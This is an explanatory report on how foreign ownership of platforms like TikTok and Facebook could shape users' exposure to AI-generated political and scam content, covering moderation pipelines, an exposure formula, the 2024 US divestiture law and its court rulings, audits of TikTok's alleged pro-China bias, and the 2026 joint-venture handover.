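# Foreign Ownership of Social Media Platforms and Exposure to AI-Generated Political and Fraudulent Content

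## How a state could reach foreign users through a platform

Most large social media platforms are owned in one country and have most of their users in others. Meta, an American company, runs Facebook and Instagram, Elon Musk controls X from the United States, and ByteDance, based in Beijing, built TikTok. A platform's home state is the state with legal power over its owner, and a host state is any other state whose residents use the platform. For Facebook, the United States is the home state and Taiwan is one of many host states.

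Governments in host states worry that a home state could use its power over the owner to change what people abroad see. That worry motivated the 2024 American law that pushed ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. It has grown with the spread of synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are used for fraud and for influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them.

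A home state that wanted to shape what foreigners see would have to work through decisions the platform already makes. There are about half a dozen of these.

### The path of a video and of an advertisement

One hypothetical item is an AI-generated video in which a candidate in a host state's election confesses to taking a bribe. Another is an advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of a famous businessman recommends an investment fund that does not exist.

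Content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label, restrict or allow content, starts with written rules on what those decisions should be. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces the company's rules in full. Creators must label AI content that shows realistic scenes or people. Even with a label, TikTok bans AI content that misleads about a matter of public importance. One of its examples is a public figure falsely linked to criminal behavior, so the confession video breaks the rules even if it is labeled.

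Other platforms have different rules on AI content. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in the summer of 2026. Only X did not require creators to label AI content, though it prohibits certain kinds of manipulated media. Instagram required labels on video and audio but not on still images.

European law adds some pressure to label AI-generated content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess risks, explain removals and give researchers data. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure a platform might take, but does not make it compulsory. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies that make AI tools to put machine-readable marks in their output. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, unless they act in a purely personal capacity, but people who intend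 to deceive are unlikely to comply.

Next, the platform has to detect that the video is synthetic. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' written policies, found two methods. Nine platforms look for signals that the AI tool attached to the file, such as metadata or a watermark. Some also use classifiers, programs trained to recognise AI content that carries no such signal. TikTok runs automated checks before a post appears, removing clear violations immediately and sending doubtful ones to human moderators.

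Platforms are uneven at reading the signals in AI-generated files. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to the four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a detectable signal. The test was easy because nobody had tried to remove the signals, as a careful forger would. The platforms also stripped most of the signals during processing, so a video downloaded from one site and reposted on another may reach the second site with fewer signals.

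If detection succeeds, the platform can attach a provenance label, a mark or embedded record showing that an item was made with AI. These labels are often missing from the posts that most need them. In a hand-checked sample of 500 posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found a platform-applied label on only 33% of the deepfakes, which had a median of 160,000 views. The 33% is a rough figure because the sample is small and AI video is hard to tell from real video by eye.

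The recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user is shown, then determines how many people see the video. TikTok can leave a video up but keep it out of the For You feed, where most viewing begins. It does this, for example, with realistic content on public matters that it has not yet confirmed as AI-made. It may also send videos with many views back to human moderators. The recommender is the hardest point of control to inspect from outside, because a video kept out of feeds still has its page and link, and to an outsider it looks like a video that few people liked.

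Last comes removal. The time between the posting of an item and its removal is the takedown delay.

The investment advertisement reaches users differently, because somebody pays for it and the platform reviews it before it runs. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review is mostly automated and usually takes less than 24 hours. It can cover the images, text, targeting and linked web page, and Meta can re-review a live advertisement or restrict the account that bought it. According to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, the company also compares faces in suspect advertisements with numerical summaries of public figures' photographs. This ought to help with the fake businessman. In *Misleading and false content* (2025), TikTok says it will reject or restrict advertisements with undisclosed AI content and bans false endorsements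 by public figures.

How strictly a platform screens advertisers depends on a threshold that outsiders do not normally see. A Reuters investigation, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected scammers more to advertise, but an advertiser rated 90% likely to be a fraudster could still buy space. Meta's spokesman said the surcharge was meant to make suspect advertisers less competitive.

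Researchers need data to check any of this, and platforms also control that data. The DSA gives researchers a right of access, but the research interfaces leave out AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape the posts. The European Union's public database of moderation decisions records when an item went up and when the platform acted, but not when the platform first noticed the item or how many people saw it (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*).

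### Counting what people see

Exposure is how often users are actually shown a given kind of content, as opposed to how much of it is posted. Facebook (2019) made the case for measuring it in a sentence: "The way content causes harm on the internet is by being seen." A simple formula breaks exposure into parts:

Exposure = N × V × f

N is the number of items posted. V is the average number of views each would get if moderators left it alone. f is the share of those views that occur before the platform acts, so f is 0 if the platform stops an item at upload and 1 if it never acts.

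Suppose an influence operation posts 200 fake videos that would each draw 10,000 views. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the platform does | N | V | f | Exposure | Removals it can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 10,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Labels every video | 200 | 10,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Removes each after three-quarters of its views | 200 | 10,000 | 0.75 | 1,500,000 | 200 |
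| Removes each after a tenth of its views | 200 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 200 |
| Halves their reach in the recommender | 200 | 5,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

One of the two rows with removals leaves more than seven times as much exposure as the other. They would look identical in a transparency report (a platform's published account of its removals, labels and government requests) that gave only the number of items removed. Halving the videos' reach in the recommender reduces exposure more than slow removal does, but adds nothing to the removal count.

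Labelling a post as AI-generated informs viewers but leaves the view count, V, roughly unchanged. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), which examined synthetic posts on TikTok, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled ones. Some of the user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that engagement can fall when a label appears. If so, V drops a little.

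Realistic values of f are high. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, followed public Facebook posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian and modelled how much engagement each post would eventually get. Removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement, which puts f between 0.70 and 0.76. Removals came too late to prevent more, because a post collected half of its engagement in a median of three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025). The posts were mostly spam, and engagement (likes, shares, comments) is a proxy for views, so the range is only a rough guide to deepfakes. Delay also mattered in simulations by Truong and colleagues, where removal within about nine hours stopped nearly all the spread of illegal content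 and removal after 46 days stopped almost none.

TikTok's figure is more encouraging. Over 96% of the content its automated systems removed for rule violations in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it, so f is zero for those items. But the figure covers only violations the automation caught, and a good deepfake is the kind of content it would miss.

The average V also leaves out how unevenly attention is distributed. In the Facebook data, the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of all engagement. If views of the 200 invented videos followed that pattern, two videos would account for 1.16 million of the 2 million views. A platform could block the other 198 at upload and report that it had stopped 99% of the operation, while still letting through more than half of the views.

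Some platforms publish measures based on views. Google estimates YouTube's Violative View Rate by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers, according to its *Transparency Report*. The rate is a share of all views on the site, so a tiny percentage can still be a great many views. Other headline figures are counts. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but people can see an advertisement and lose money to it without reporting it.

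The difference between what is posted and what users see matters for propaganda too. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) found that TikTok videos by pro-China foreign influencers got more engagement than Chinese state media on almost every measure. But those influencers appeared in users' feeds rarely compared with non-political content.

### Four routes from a state to a foreign viewer

The most direct route is for a state to order a company within its jurisdiction to do something, which the company may have no lawful way to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, as Sifaoui (2026) explains in *The TikTok saga*, and American officials read it as covering ByteDance. A state does not need to hold shares to give such orders. By ByteDance's own account, institutional investors own about 60% of it, and founders and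 employees hold roughly 20% each, which Leerssen (2026) notes in *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation* is more dispersed than Meta's ownership. Beijing's hold comes from the company's location. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) notes that states also pressure platforms informally or covertly, for example to take down politically sensitive posts. In the formula, an order to the recommender team would change V, and an order to moderators to work more slowly would raise f.

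A state can also have leverage over a company outside its legal control if the company earns money in its territory. China bars its citizens from Meta's platforms but lets Chinese businesses advertise on them to foreigners. Those businesses brought Meta over $18 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue, according to the Reuters investigation. Beijing could end this trade, and Meta's managers know that without being told.

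A home state can also protect a platform from foreign regulators, through trade threats, diplomacy or the courts, without interfering with its content. Leerssen recounts that when Meta abandoned professional fact-checking in January 2025, it also announced that it would work with President Trump to oppose foreign regulation, including the DSA. If such pressure succeeds, the host state enforces its rules less and f rises for everything those rules cover, both scams and political content.

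The remaining route requires no action from the home state, which only has to refrain from making the company answer the host state. A host state can fine a company or summon its managers only if the company has staff, assets or a legal representative within reach. If the owner is abroad and ignores letters, the host state can do little short of blocking the service, as Taiwan did over fraud on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing pictures and shopping tips.

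### What each explanation predicts

When a deepfake stays up for a week in a host state, the platform's home state may be responsible, but there are at least three more ordinary explanations. The platform may have been protecting its income, it may have lacked moderators who speak the language, or the host state's law may not have required the platform to do better. Any of the four could leave the same video online, so telling them apart requires looking at patterns across many items, platforms and countries.

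| Explanation | Moderation should follow | On rival platforms | After a change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State command | The home state's interests | No such pattern | The pattern changes |
| Revenue | The income at stake | Similar wherever the income is similar | Little change if the business stays the same |
| Capacity | Language and market size | The same languages fare badly | Little change unless staffing changes |
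| Host state's law | The host state's rules and penalties | Similar on every platform the law reaches | Little change |

State command is the easiest explanation to test in principle because its prediction is the most specific. Outside auditors could upload pairs of fake videos in the same language and of the same quality, one helping the home state's side and one hurting it. If both stay up, moderation is weak. If only the helpful one stays up, and only on the platform with that home state, state command starts to look likely.

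A new owner's own politics complicate the change-of-owner test. Leerssen draws on media research suggesting that dispersed shareholders mostly want profit, whereas a single controlling owner may pursue political aims even at a loss. His main example is Musk, who had Twitter's algorithm adjusted to boost his own posts after he bought the platform, now called X. A shift in moderation after a sale would therefore show that ownership matters, but not whether a government or a private owner was behind it.

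A platform motivated by revenue would be lenient towards whoever pays it. This motive helps explain leniency towards scam advertisements, but it explains much less about unpaid political videos, which earn a platform very little. It is easy to confuse with the dependence route because both predict that Meta would be lenient towards Chinese advertisers. The two differ on posts that criticise Beijing, which a company would have reason to restrict if it feared losing access to the Chinese market, but not if it only wanted to protect its advertising income from scammers.

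Moderation capacity may differ by language. In the Facebook study's sample, the platform removed 0.7% of English posts, 0.5% of Russian posts and 0.2% of Ukrainian posts, all under the same owner and global rules. Facebook could be better at moderating English, or the English pages could have posted more spam. The researchers could not see why any given post was removed.

The legal explanation has some direct support. Meta restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local law in the second half of 2025, and automated blocking in Indonesia alone was large enough to noticeably change the worldwide total. Reuters also reported a 2024 plan in which Meta would focus its anti-scam work on countries where it feared regulators would soon act. If Meta carried out the plan, two host states would see quite different numbers of scams even though the platform's home state was the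 same, and ownership could not explain the difference.

### Why the ability to interfere is not evidence of interference

China's legal power over ByteDance did not change when TikTok's moderation got better or worse, and it covered cooking videos as much as videos about Taiwan, so it cannot explain why TikTok's treatment of videos varied. That power makes interference more likely before anyone has looked at the evidence. After that, only a finding that would be unusual without interference should change the estimated likelihood much.

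Suppose, for illustration, that a fake video favouring the home state would survive a week 90% of the time if the state were interfering, and 85% of the time if the platform were merely bad at moderating content in the local language. Finding one that survived would barely raise the odds of interference, multiplying them by 90/85, or about 1.06.

Courts and security agencies reasonably ask a different question. In upholding the TikTok law, the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2024) accepted the government's prediction that ByteDance and TikTok "would try to comply" if Beijing asked them to manipulate content. It held that a government need not wait for a risk to materialise. According to the same opinion, the government conceded that it "lacks specific intelligence" of China coercing TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. Eric Goldman's blog post *DC Circuit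 Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* cites this concession as a sign that the concern was still conjecture. The court also cited the government's report that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. Because that claim is about conduct, it counts for more than any statute, though the public opinion gives no details that outsiders could check.

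The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because the least visible way to interfere is through the recommender, and outsiders can seldom see what it would have done otherwise. If a state had a platform cut V by a third for one kind of video, every post would stay up and every link would still work.

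## The US case against Chinese ownership of TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act without waiting for proof that Beijing had changed what Americans see on TikTok. The Act treats a hostile state's control of an app as a danger in itself. It required ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business, meaning to give up ownership and control of it. Otherwise, the app would be removed from American app stores.

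The government's case rested mainly on what Beijing could do. Outside researchers looking for signs that TikTok already favours China have found several odd patterns that are hard to interpret.

### What the 2024 law requires

The Act covers apps that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls. It bars app stores from distributing these apps, and hosting companies from running them, for people in the United States. Companies that do so face heavy fines. The Act does not punish users or give TikTok direct orders.

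According to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the law and let the President add others. He can designate a social app with more than a million monthly users if one of the four countries the law covers controls it and he finds that the app poses a significant threat to national security. He must first give public notice and send Congress a report. Apps mainly for product or travel reviews are exempt.

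A company counts as adversary-controlled if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal home in one of the four countries. It also counts if it is subject to the direction of people or companies based there, or if they together own at least 20% of it, directly or through other companies, so two Chinese shareholders with 10% each would be enough.

The 20% ownership threshold made no difference to ByteDance, because the Act names the company, but it matters for a buyer. If Chinese holders kept 20% of a new company, the app would still fall under the Act, whereas at 19.9% it would pass this test. Sifaoui notes that ByteDance kept nearly 20% of the joint venture that took over the American app in 2026.

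A shareholder with 19.9% can still have a great deal of influence if it also supplies the technology. The Act therefore requires the President to find that a sale has ended any operational relationship with the old owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data. On a plain reading, a sale would not meet this requirement if the new owner licensed ByteDance's recommender and let ByteDance's engineers keep updating it. But the Act leaves the finding to the President, so how strict the requirement is depends on how he interprets it.

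ByteDance had 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell TikTok's US operations, and the President could grant one extension of up to 90 days. TikTok argued that nobody could separate the American app from the rest of the platform in that time, and the government did not dispute this.

The Act followed years of failed negotiations. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell in 2020, TikTok sued, and the court paused the case while the Biden administration negotiated. In August 2022 TikTok made a final offer to put its American operations in a separate subsidiary with government-approved managers, let the software company Oracle inspect its code, and give the government power to shut the app down in some circumstances.

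Officials rejected the offer because ByteDance executives would still have directed the American business, some American data would still have gone to China, and officials doubted that they could detect a breach. They also did not think that reviewing every line of code would be enough, because Beijing could act through commercial features that a code review would not expose. TikTok already promotes some videos, a practice it calls heating, and holds others back, and decisions to do so need not appear in the source code.

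### Beijing's powers over ByteDance

Besides the National Intelligence Law, American officials cited a 2015 law that requires citizens and companies to support the security authorities. They also cited a 2017 cybersecurity law, which they read as giving the state full access to Chinese companies' data. All three laws impose broad duties to cooperate, and none mentions what a recommender system should show foreigners.

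The Polish study *Algorithm Manipulation China's Image on TikTok as Seen by Polish Users* (NASK, 2026) cites a 2022 Chinese regulation that requires recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy" in line with the Communist Party's message. The regulation covers services offered inside mainland China, so it applies to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, but not to TikTok. It is still relevant because it means ByteDance already runs one recommendation algorithm under political instructions.

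Since 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to name one of its three directors. ByteDance says the stake concerns its services inside China and has no bearing on TikTok. American officials told the appeals court that ByteDance had a Communist Party committee, led by the company's chief editor, and that in 2022 the committee had at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers.

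Where the engineers work probably matters more than the shares or the committee. ByteDance owns TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and ByteDance staff develop and maintain it in China, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

ByteDance replied that several barriers limited Beijing's influence over what Americans saw on TikTok. TikTok Inc. is a Californian company. The American version of the recommendation system ran on Oracle's servers, and Oracle and TikTok's American subsidiary reviewed updates to the code. The subsidiary also had to approve any decision to promote or demote a video in the United States. TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over data because Beijing had more efficient ways to get it.

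These would be serious obstacles if they worked as described, but TikTok's own evidence weakened the claim that they did. To show that a sale was impractical, its witnesses testified that the American app was "highly integrated" with ByteDance and that ByteDance would keep complete control over source code development. The appeals judges quoted that testimony against the company. TikTok could not easily argue both that the American app was independent and that it could not survive alone.

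There is also some evidence that ByteDance has moderated and promoted content in China's favor. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), by a research group that works with Rutgers University, collects the main press reports. In 2019 the *Guardian* reported that TikTok had told its moderators to censor videos that mentioned Tiananmen Square. That year TikTok also blocked an American teenager who had posted about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and later restored her account. In 2022 former employees of TopBuzz, a ByteDance news app, said the company had promoted soft pro-China stories and suppressed criticism.

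These reports do not establish who gave the instruction. A company headquartered in Beijing has its own reasons to avoid annoying the government and might censor without any order.

### What the two courts relied on

TikTok and a group of its users challenged the Act under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The appeals court upheld the Act on 6 December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it for different reasons on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

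The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test, applied. It requires the government to have a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve about as well. The judges accepted two interests and held that each was enough on its own. The first was stopping China from collecting data on Americans, which it could use for blackmail, espionage or improving its AI, and the second was stopping China from secretly manipulating what TikTok shows.

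Much of the argument depended on the manipulation being secret. The judges agreed that Americans may watch as much Chinese propaganda as they like, and noted that new owners could show exactly the same videos after a sale. But they held that Congress could prevent a foreign government from tilting the selection without viewers knowing. For the same reason, they rejected milder remedies such as disclosure rules or government counter-speech. A warning label helps with propaganda that people can see, but does little about videos that the recommender never shows them.

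The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that TikTok had manipulated content in the United States at Beijing's direction. This did not sway the judges, who thought the lack of evidence might reflect the government's limited ability to monitor TikTok. They also found it "striking" that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at Beijing's direction anywhere.

Neither point is strong evidence of interference. If monitoring was poor, the government would lack evidence whether or not China had interfered. A company's silence in a lawsuit is suggestive, but its lawyers have good reason to avoid making claims about everything its staff have done in every country.

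The U.S. Supreme Court relied only on the concern about data collection. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening far more speech than necessary. The Court found that the Act met this test as a way to keep the personal data of 170 million Americans from China. The justices did not decide whether the fear of manipulation could justify the Act, because the record persuaded them that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone.

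TikTok's users had objected that a concern about data could not explain why the Act also banned cooperation on the algorithm. The justices answered that ByteDance trains the algorithm on users' data, so cooperating on the algorithm would tend to involve sharing that data. They therefore upheld this ban as a way to protect data, even though it is the clause that most directly concerns what people see.

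No justice dissented. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately, praising the Court for not endorsing the government's argument on manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, since newspapers also choose stories without explaining why. He was also pleased that the Court had not considered the classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not see.

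| | Appeals court, December 2024 | Supreme Court, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Strict scrutiny, assumed | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Data collection | Sufficient alone | Sufficient alone |
| Secret manipulation of content | Sufficient alone | Left undecided |
| Did China manipulate content in the US? | No specific intelligence; risk accepted as a prediction | Not addressed |

The Supreme Court ruled only that Congress could act to protect Americans' data. It did not confirm that China used TikTok for propaganda, though people sometimes cite the ruling as if it had.

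### Hashtag counts on TikTok and Instagram

Researchers tried to supply the missing evidence. In November 2023 TikTok responded to accusations of anti-Israel bias by comparing how often certain hashtags appeared on TikTok and on Instagram. A month later, the Network Contagion Research Institute used the same method to study subjects that matter to Beijing.

Its analysts chose 60 hashtags prominent on both platforms and, between 8 and 12 December 2023, collected post counts for each from TikTok's advertising portal and Instagram's search pages. Since Instagram had more users, they expected it to have 1.5 to 2 posts for every one on TikTok. The ratios for pop culture and American politics were close to that range, but those for subjects sensitive to China were not.

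The most obvious innocent explanation is Instagram's head start, since it opened in 2010 and TikTok in 2017, and the counts are running totals. The last column below, which is not from the institute, shows what share of Instagram's posts would have to be older than TikTok for this to explain the ratio, assuming people posted at the normal ratio of two Instagram posts to one TikTok post once both apps existed. If that share is p, the ratio is 2/(1 − p), so p = 1 − 2/ratio.

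| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post | Share of Instagram posts that would have to predate TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | About 2 | None |
| Pro-Palestinian | 1.3 | None |
| Pro-Israel | 6.2 | 68% |
| Ukraine | 8.5 | 76% |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 | 82% |
| Taiwan | 15.3 | 87% |
| Tibet | 37.7 | 95% |

The institute saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

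Critics of the report included the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which published a rebuttal. The platforms' different ages clearly matter, because Tibet and some of the Hong Kong protests were in the news more before TikTok existed. The pop-culture hashtags are a poor control for this, because people mostly post about current celebrities, and TikTok already existed when those posts were made.

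But Instagram's greater age cannot explain the whole difference. Posts supporting Ukraine date largely from after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the Uyghur camps became international news only around 2018, so it seems unlikely that three-quarters or more of Instagram's posts on these subjects were older than TikTok.

Regional availability accounts for more of the gap. TikTok withdrew from Hong Kong in 2020, and India banned it the same year. The people most likely to post about Hong Kong therefore could not use TikTok, and neither could the large community of Tibetan exiles in India. TikTok's users are also younger, and young people are more sympathetic to the Palestinians than their parents are, so one would expect fewer pro-Israel hashtags on TikTok even without interference.

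The institute's most dramatic finding was in the opposite direction. Hashtags for Kashmiri independence were over 600 times as common on TikTok as on Instagram, and one of them had over 225 million posts, about ten times as many as all the other political hashtags in the sample combined. The institute found it hard to imagine this happening without the platform's knowledge, but automated posting or a counting error seems at least as likely. It is also unclear why Beijing would want an independent Kashmir, since China controls part of the region.

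A more basic objection is that hashtag counts measure the wrong thing. J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, wrote in a comment on *TikTok Editorial Analysis* (2024), a post on security expert Schneier's blog, that nobody can infer a biased algorithm from the number of posts per hashtag, and that TikTok's own use of an unreliable method did not justify repeating it. In the exposure formula, the counts measure N, the number of items posted. A recommender that hid videos about Tibet would lower V, the views each one gets, and could leave N unchanged. Mass deletion would lower the counts, as would users giving up on a subject because nobody saw their videos, but low counts could also reflect a lack of interest.

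In a narrower public reply, a TikTok spokesperson said that the company had blocked the "China Virus" hashtag because it was fuelling violence, and that the report had ignored this, according to NBC News' *TikTok's content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*. TikTok then switched off the tool that had supplied the counts, so nobody can repeat the analysis, as the Network Contagion Research Institute complained in a follow-up report. Removing the tool looks bad, but a company might also do that in response to one embarrassing headline.

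The gaps for Ukraine and the Uyghurs are larger than age alone can explain, though nobody has measured how much regional and audience differences contribute. This modest remaining anomaly was a good reason to look at what TikTok shows people, which the institute did next.

### Search results and beliefs about China

*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed article by researchers at Rutgers and the institute. They set up 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. The researchers used each account to search for only one word, "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" or "Tiananmen", so that one search would not affect another. They then scrolled through the results and watched each video for at least 15 seconds. According to Net Influencer,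 a trade publication, they analysed the first 300 videos from each search.

The researchers classed each video as critical of the Chinese government, favourable to it, neutral or irrelevant. TikTok returned far fewer critical videos than Instagram or YouTube. This is better evidence than the hashtag counts because it shows what a user would see.

The interpretation of these results depends partly on how the researchers classified videos. They counted tourist promotion by state-owned companies and idyllic scenes of rural life as "favourable". They also treated large numbers of irrelevant or neutral videos as a possible sign of deliberate distraction, because Chinese authorities use that tactic at home. But a search for "Xinjiang" on an app full of travel and food videos would bring up scenery anyway, and a bad search engine returns irrelevant results on every subject. Searches on topics equally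 awkward for another government would have helped to distinguish deliberate manipulation from these other explanations.

Finkelstein and colleagues next tried to rule out ordinary popularity as an explanation. Critical videos attracted more likes and comments than favourable ones, but TikTok still showed a disproportionate amount of favourable material. The researchers took this as a sign of manipulation.

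The argument is weakest in assuming that likes and comments drive the ranking. TikTok's recommender also learns from what people watch, and watch time can favour different videos than likes and comments do. In the *Foreign influencer operations* experiment, people who were free to scroll watched an average of 28% of each pro-China influencer video, compared with 20% of each entertainment video. The experiment did not include videos critical of China, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that a recommender designed to hold attention could favour some pro-China videos without anyone instructing it to.

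The third part was a survey of 1,214 Americans. Heavy TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record and were more interested in visiting the country. The link held after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent on other platforms. In the Network Contagion Research Institute's earlier account, people who used TikTok for over three hours a day had roughly 50% more pro-China attitudes than non-users.

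Surveys like this cannot establish whether TikTok use or views of China came first. People who already find China interesting may spend more time on an app with many videos about it, and people who distrust China may have deleted the app after hearing about the dispute in Congress.

### The Republican skew in 2024

Researchers have also examined American party politics on TikTok, where the results are clearer but their link to China is weaker. These audits use sock puppets, which are fake accounts programmed to like certain videos, and record what the recommender then offers them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reviews one that covered the 2024 presidential race. In that audit, TikTok steered accounts towards Republican-leaning videos even when the auditors had trained them on Democratic ones, and left-leaning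 accounts saw more opposing material than right-leaning accounts did. Videos attacking the opposing party accounted for most of the skew.

ByteDance had a motive to favor Donald Trump, whatever the Chinese government wanted. President Biden had signed the law that threatened the company, while Trump, who had tried to force a sale in 2020, later promised to save the app. When TikTok briefly went offline in January 2025, it told users that Trump had indicated he would work on a solution. But this was a business motive, and an American owner facing a ban might have had it too.

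Beijing's own interest is harder to identify. Trump was campaigning on steep tariffs against Chinese goods, and majorities in both parties had voted for the divestiture law. One could argue that China cares less about who wins than about Americans hating each other, which attack videos encourage. But these videos also keep people watching, which is enough to explain why any recommender would spread them.

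A later audit makes it less likely that a standing political instruction caused the skew. Pecher and colleagues used 68 accounts on American internet connections, 64 of them in September 2025, when ByteDance still owned the American app. An AI model classified each video's topic and stance, and its stance labels matched human ones for 94% of test videos about American politics. Recommendations on American politics drifted towards videos that opposed right-wing politics, the reverse of the 2024 finding. The researchers suggest that events in the country may be responsible. A recommender that promotes whatever makes people angry would tend to favour videos opposing whichever party holds power.

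Beijing may have turned against Trump by 2025 because of the tariffs, as someone convinced of Chinese control could argue. But if a Republican skew and an anti-Republican skew both count as evidence of Chinese influence, neither is strong evidence of it.

### Whether pro-China videos change minds

Even if Beijing manipulated the feed, this would matter politically only if the videos affected viewers. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) is the best test so far because, unlike a survey, it assigned videos at random. The researchers recruited about 8,600 Americans and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. They built a working copy of the TikTok app, which participants used for four minutes.

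Some participants saw real TikTok videos by pro-China influencers mixed into their feed, some saw videos from Chinese state media, and a control group saw only non-political videos. One-fifth of the participants had to watch every video to the end, while the others could skip videos as they would on the real app.

Influencer videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 points on a four-point scale among people who could skip them, and by 0.17 among those who could not. A 0.21-point rise is equivalent to about one person in five moving up one point. Views of China's economy, culture and political system also improved. The most persuasive videos tended to show modern cities, electric cars and high-speed trains, and the top one featured a Chinese influencer explaining why China supposedly has no homelessness.

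State media videos, by contrast, lowered favourability by 0.09 points in both groups, although the drop might have been due to chance in the smaller group, which could not skip videos. Videos that criticised the United States or displayed Chinese military power did particularly badly. Each extra minute of influencer content raised favourability by about 0.1 points, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05.

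These effects are large for four minutes of video, but the researchers measured them immediately afterwards and do not know whether they last. Neither kind of video changed how many people signed a petition commemorating the Tiananmen killings and condemning the Chinese government. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see Chinese government content, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

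The result supports part of the American case. A recommender that showed more of these influencers could plausibly make its users friendlier to China, and few would notice, because the videos look like travel clips. But the influencers could post the same clips on Instagram or YouTube, which are not Chinese-owned, and many earn money from views alone. The researchers estimated that the median account that qualified for TikTok's payments made $400 to $800 a month, though they could not see whether any government also paid the influencers. A Chinese owner could also increase the videos' reach, but the experiment did not test this because the researchers controlled the feed.

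None of these studies examined AI-generated content separately. The hashtag and search studies sorted posts by subject and slant, the election audits by political side, and the experiments by who had published the video. An AI-generated tour of a Chinese city and a filmed one would have gone into the same category, so the studies cannot show whether TikTok treated synthetic videos differently or whether such videos persuade people more than filmed ones.

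## TikTok in the United States after its 2026 change of owner

On 22 January 2026, ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, and kept a minority stake. This is the closest any large platform has come to an experiment on ownership, because the majority owner changed while the app and its users stayed the same. If Beijing had been shaping what Americans saw on TikTok, what they saw should have changed after the transfer.

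The change of owner is a rather poor experiment in the effects of ownership. ByteDance kept some of the decisions that matter most, and the researchers who studied the app afterwards looked for bias on American politics and on Israel and the Palestinians, but did not test how the app treated subjects sensitive to China.

### What changed hands

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists the venture's owners. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX manage the venture and hold 15% each. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the divestiture law's 20% limit. Smaller investors, including Michael Dell's family office and an affiliate of the trading firm Susquehanna, hold the other 35.1%.

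Most of the board's seven directors are American, and one is Shou Chew, who runs TikTok's global business for ByteDance. ByteDance's shares carry too few votes to change who sits on the board, according to *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law.

Management changed much less than ownership. The chief executive, Adam Presser, and the security chief, Will Farrell, both came from the subsidiary that ByteDance had set up to protect American data, and the founders describe the venture as built on that subsidiary. Many of the same people were probably still moderating content in the first few months, which made an abrupt change in moderation less likely during that period.

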